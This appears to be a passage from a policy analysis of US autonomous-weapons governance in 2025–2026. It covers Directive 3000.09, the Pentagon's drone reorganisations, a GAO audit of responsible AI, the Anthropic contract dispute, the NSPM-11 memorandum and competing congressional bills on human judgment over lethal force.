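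A weapon is autonomous under Directive 3000.09 only if it can strike without an operator making the decision. Target recognition comes closer to this than navigation or coordination, but when software marks a tank on a screen, the operator still decides whether to strike. Of the named systems, the Altius came nearest to full autonomy, though public descriptions of it conflict.

Coordination among drones was more a goal than a proven ability. One official said the second group of systems would probably focus on software that let drones work together "to create lethal effects" against different threats, but in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still expected swarming to require further advances in AI, communications or both. Swarming can also blur the line between coordinating an attack and deciding what to strike. An operator who selects five specific launchers and lets the drones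 divide them up has still chosen the targets, but if the drones are allowed to add a sixth launcher that they find on the way, the software has chosen that one.

### Why jamming and numbers favor decisions on board

A drone's remote operator needs a radio link to receive video and send commands. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise, and can do the same to the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. Designers therefore have a reason to automate navigation first, for example by having the drone compare the ground below with stored images.

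A strike drone poses a harder problem. If it loses its link after the operator has picked a tank, software can keep the camera locked on that tank and finish the attack, and the drone still counts as semi-autonomous. If jamming starts before anyone has picked a target, the drone must turn back, wait, or select a target itself. Turning back is safe but may make the drone useless wherever the enemy jams well. Designing the drone to select its own target generally triggers the senior review.

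Jamming does not always force that choice. An operator can pick a bridge or a parked aircraft before launch, as crews have long done with cruise missiles. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones on fiber-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect. These cables are too short for most missions across the Pacific. The pressure is greatest for moving targets that nobody can locate before launch, such as ships and missile launchers, which would matter a great deal in a war with China.

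Large numbers of drones can overload their operators even when the communication links work. If *N* drones each report a possible target every *T* seconds, and an operator needs *t* seconds to check each report, the force needs *N* × *t* / *T* operators doing nothing else. In an invented example, 1,000 drones that each report every ten minutes, with 30 seconds per check, would require 50 operators. If only ten were available, they would have at most six seconds per check. A person could then approve every strike but have almost no time to think. Commanders can hire more operators, fly fewer drones, have software filter the reports, approve targets in groups, or let the drones decide. Several of these options preserve a real human choice, but they give up some of the speed or savings that made large numbers attractive.

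Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that Pentagon officials insisted humans would always be in control. Experts interviewed for the article expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used swarms. The two views are partly compatible, because the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Bajak found little dispute, even among Pentagon officials, that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing such a weapon.

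### From many drone programs to one manager

When Replicator's two years ended, the Pentagon moved its first phase to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command, the headquarters for elite units. Hicks and Sherman cite Wall Street Journal reporting that delays were one reason for the move. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it in secret.

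Much more money was available by then. A budget law that President Trump signed in July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, about as much as Replicator had planned to spend in a year. Hicks and Sherman estimate from many budget lines that the law put a total of $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of capability Replicator had bought. This total is not the new group's own budget.

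On 1 July 2026 the Pentagon went further and placed all its unmanned and autonomous systems under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary. The manager oversees the development and purchase of both drones and defenses against them, according to *Pentagon Establishes New Drone Portfolio Manager Role* (Collins, 2026). In a statement reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell argued that adversaries together produced millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States had to match that pace.

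The change took authority from the services, as Scanlon reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026). Hicks had left the services in charge of buying Replicator's systems, partly because Senate appropriators insisted on it and partly because she thought a central office would have little lasting effect on how the services worked. Hegseth chose a central office, which may well buy drones faster but also brings the pressure for speed closer to an official who helps restrain it. The deputy secretary, who can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, now directly supervises the manager responsible for fielding drones quickly. The reorganization did not itself change the review.

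### Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would become the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct forces in a region or for a particular function, while the services recruit, train and equip those forces. The new command would do some of both, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities".

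His reason was the war in Ukraine, which he said showed the need for a system built to adapt rather than for any one type of drone. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes his plan to link operators with entrepreneurs in quick cycles of use and redesign, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

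In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its directors include Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, which sells the Altius to the Pentagon. Critics saw the same conflict of interest in NSCAI, but Luckey's is more direct because his company makes the weapons.

A memo of 30 November recorded approval of the command's mission, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the armed forces and industry together to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. The command is also to win "the cost exchange" by making defense more expensive than attack, which was also the aim behind Replicator. Initial operation is due by 1 October 2027.

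The command needs legislation, and under the memo the team must consult Congress by 31 December 2026 about the powers it wants. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, which Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That would let the work begin, but only with powers Hegseth already holds, so Congress could still attach conditions to any further powers, including conditions on human judgment.

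The rapid redesign that Hegseth wants will make Directive 3000.09 harder to apply. Since 2023, the directive has required a new senior review if engineers substantially change an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets. Engineers who update a drone's software every few weeks will often have to judge whether a change is substantial. Too many reviews will slow the updates that keep the drone useful, but with too few, troops may use a drone that differs a good deal from the one officials approved. A single command that both buys and uses drones would have a strong interest in judging that changes are too small to need review.

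### The 2026 audit of responsible AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined how well the Pentagon oversees its AI projects in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), published on 14 October 2026, two weeks after the Quantico speech. The audit covered "responsible AI", the department's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. In May 2021 the deputy secretary turned the AI Ethical Principles into six tenets, which cover governance, the trust of troops, checks throughout a product's life, requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and a trained workforce. The tenets are not binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR for *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they were a memo and not a department instruction.

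By February 2026, the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, one from each of ten parts of the department, including the five armed services and Special Operations Command. The projects included software that recognizes targets and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Most teams had at least begun to follow the tenets. However, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.

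GAO cautions that the sample does not represent the department. Even if it had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of four in ten would have a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The survey can show that certain problems exist, but not how common they are. Responsible teams should look for risks, so the six that found some are not necessarily the worrying ones. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why officials did not yet know about monitoring. Because the projects were not all weapons, the survey does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09.

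The findings about the central office are stronger because they do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorized ten posts in its Responsible AI Division, but only three were filled in February 2026, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

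The division belongs to the office of the chief digital and AI officer, who used to report to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon made that office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, a move that the Congressional Research Service (2025) called "an effective demotion". The stated aim was to unify AI strategy and development. Less than a year later, the new drone manager began reporting directly to the deputy secretary, as the AI chief had before the move.

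GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and act on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

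## Speed as policy and the dispute over limits in 2026

While reorganizing its drone programs, the Pentagon was also trying to adopt AI faster in general. In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh" those of "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how reliably a system does what its makers and users intend. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) wrote that the strategy seemed to prize speed above all else.

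Hegseth told the department to give its personnel new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. He started seven "pace-setting" projects, including Swarm Forge, which pairs elite units with technologists to test new ways of fighting, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

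The strategy did not amend Directive 3000.09, so the senior review and the legal review stayed in force. Because the directive is a departmental policy and not a statute, the new board could in principle waive it, but the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review.

Congress had just set a slower pace. Under the defense authorization act for 2026, the Pentagon has until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that companies release new frontier models many times a year. The act also requires the Pentagon, when it writes security rules for AI contractors, to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth has already decided that question in favor of speed. His judgment is reasonable for office software,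 where most errors do little harm, but not for unreliable weapons.

### Anthropic's two limits

The "any lawful use" rule soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military was already using Claude on classified networks. The company wanted to keep two limits, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved.

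Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and would endanger both troops and civilians. He did not oppose the weapons in principle and accepted that the country might one day need them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and browsing, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent the harm.

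Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in either use. Officials objected to a vendor having any say. In their view, law and department policy already set the limits, the elected government answers for them, and a commander should not have to ask a company's permission during an operation. This argument is serious, since few people would want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars its missiles may be used in, and a company can change its policy without any vote.

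The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about autonomous weapons, though less than their quarrel suggested. Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the Pentagon's standard counts a commander who sends out a tank-hunting drone as involved, while Anthropic's limit would have barred the use of Claude to select the tanks.

After the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defense work and that officials had previously associated with foreign companies. Anthropic challenged two designations under separate laws in different courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25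 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

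The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any company that updates its own model has that ability, including the ones the Pentagon kept. Anthropic differed in publicly refusing certain uses. The government can argue that this refusal made interference more likely, but the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for that speech. Neither ruling decided whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets.

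### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of the designation. Its published terms allow use for all lawful purposes. They bar the Pentagon from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

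The weapons clause is weaker than it looks, because it applies only where policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate judgment. OpenAI pointed to two further protections. The contract cites the January 2023 version of the directive, and the company said that version's standards would still apply to its models if the Pentagon rewrote the directive. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, so a drone without communications could not use them.

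Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted any lawful use of its models on classified networks. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. Its agreement reportedly included wording against autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. By then, the Pentagon's own policy largely set the limits on military use of most commercial models.

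### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered a rewrite of that policy in a directive to the security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for slowing adoption while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum does not mention human oversight anywhere else, and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear.

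The adoption clause directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to supply the most advanced models "without delay". It does not list the barriers, so an official could read it as covering slow paperwork or the senior review.

A clause on assurance requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. Steerability means being able to shape a system's behavior toward given objectives. Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". This definition sets no deadline for the correction, so it covers both an operator who can call off a drone before it strikes and an engineer who reads the mission data the next day and changes the software. The AI Ethical Principles of 2020 went further by requiring the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves.

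The same clause addresses the dispute with Anthropic without naming the company. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops rely on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. This forbids giving a vendor the technical means to enforce limits on how the military uses a model, though it does not expressly forbid a contract that sets such limits. Agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

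The accountability clause is narrower than its title. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable "at every level of command" only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. The order to update Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so people must hold the authority. It lets the Pentagon decide how closely they must supervise a weapon.

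Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. The guidance had prohibited, among other uses, removing a human from critical steps in a decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review separately contained a similar commitment.

### For and against

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to give troops the best available AI "while ensuring their responsible use". OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* defended it by arguing that countries risk falling behind if they fail to build AI into their security institutions.

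A better argument is that a remote off switch is dangerous in a war, because an enemy who breaks into the vendor's network could use it too. The memorandum also orders standard testing methods within 120 days, plans for an AI test range, and research on controllability, though the range and the research depend on funding. It requires a yearly review of Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had revised only once in a decade. Even Just Security, which opposed overhauling the directive's definitions, wanted an update.

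EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's language on constitutional rights as lip service. For weapons, it is more troubling that the memorandum weakens outside checks while the Pentagon's own Responsible AI Division is short of staff. A vendor is a poor judge of military policy, but it may be the first to know that its model fails in certain conditions. The memorandum bars it from having the means to switch the model off on its own. It can still warn the Pentagon, but the warning will help only if somebody there has the time and authority to act on it.

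### The update that has not appeared

The 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September 2026. As of 5 December, the 2023 version was still the latest public text, so nobody outside the government can say whether an update exists or what it changes.

The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text but not released it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never become public. If the department has changed the directive, it must still tell the defense committees.

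Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had questioned the schedule a week after Trump signed the memorandum. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on US troops, what protected civilians in countries that host US forces, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to civilian harm. He also asked whether rivals might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to US forces.

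Competition with China can also be an argument for caution. US forces would depend heavily on allied bases in a war with China, and a drone that killed civilians in a host country could do them more harm than a few months' delay in fielding it.

### Three proposals in Congress

A defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress because it is only a policy. *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, objects to this and asks Congress to require an operator to approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgment. That rule would give people the most control of any proposal discussed here, but without an exemption it would outlaw the Phalanx gun's automatic mode.

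Members of Congress proposed less. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, the day before Trump signed the memorandum. Four days later, the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act. The framework largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and borrows heavily from Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted it.

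| Point | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Kelly's bill | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's role | Appropriate levels of human judgment | "Ultimate human responsibility" | Appropriate levels of human judgment, with consistent monitoring |
| Who approves fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Director of operational testing | Under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
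| Earliest review | Before formal development | Before fielding | Before prototyping or formal development |
| When approval lapses | After a substantial change | Retest after a significant software update | After three years |
| Must a person approve each target? | No | No | No |

Kelly's bill has the more independent reviewer, the director of operational testing. Any weapon that can select and engage targets without supervision would need the director's certification, after a team playing the enemy had tried to jam and deceive it. The Pentagon would also have to record how weapons chose their targets and collect reports of failures and near misses, as aviation authorities do. However, the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office by two-thirds.

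The bill's main design rules are also full of loopholes. They require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". If engineers design a drone to work without a radio link, they can argue that its design makes supervision inappropriate.

### Whether the Senate text binds more tightly

The committee's text would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also ban using AI for any decision to launch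 or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of these words come from the directive, and putting them into law would not make them clearer. The Coons-Reed bill defines the "levels" by risk, placing a weapon at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The definition does not specify what a person must do at either level, so the directive's main ambiguity would remain in the statute.

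The requirement to monitor weapons consistently would change more. A drone that hunts tanks out of radio contact can satisfy the directive if senior officials approve it. Because nobody could monitor that drone, it would need an exception under the Coons-Reed bill. The defense secretary would have to find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notify the defense committees, any one of which could block the exception within 30 days. Courts might not uphold that blocking power, since the Supreme Court struck down a similar legislative veto in 1983. Even without it, the secretary would have to notify Congress about such a weapon before the Pentagon used it.

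In other ways the bill is looser than the directive. It drops the under secretary for policy from the review and gives the decision to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the Pentagon's AI office. Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks would no longer have to be defending a base or a crewed platform to qualify for the exemption. The under secretary for research and engineering could also postpone an updated legal review during a conflict.

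It is unclear whether the committee's version keeps the qualifiers in Kelly's bill. The Arms Control Association lists supervision, a means of stopping the weapon and manual fail-safes among the version's requirements, without those qualifiers. If the committee dropped them, the tank-hunting drone would need some way for an operator to intervene; otherwise it might not. Basumallik and colleagues note that the committee's text does not address the deputy secretary's waiver. A department policy cannot override a statute, so the waiver would probably not apply to duties that Congress had written into law, but the omission could lead to a dispute about it.

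The House took a lighter approach. Its version would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, including ways to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. According to a summary of the subcommittee draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, it also covers AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, which goes further than the directive. The directive does not govern a program that gives an officer a list of targets, even if the officer approves every name in seconds, because the program is not a weapon.

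The Senate bill stalled in July, when senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had cleared only the committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Neither version appears to have become law by 5 December 2026, so negotiators from the two chambers may still choose between a standard set by Congress and one the Pentagon writes for itself. The committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would also create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, so the same act could both authorize a command like the one Hegseth wants and limit its weapons.
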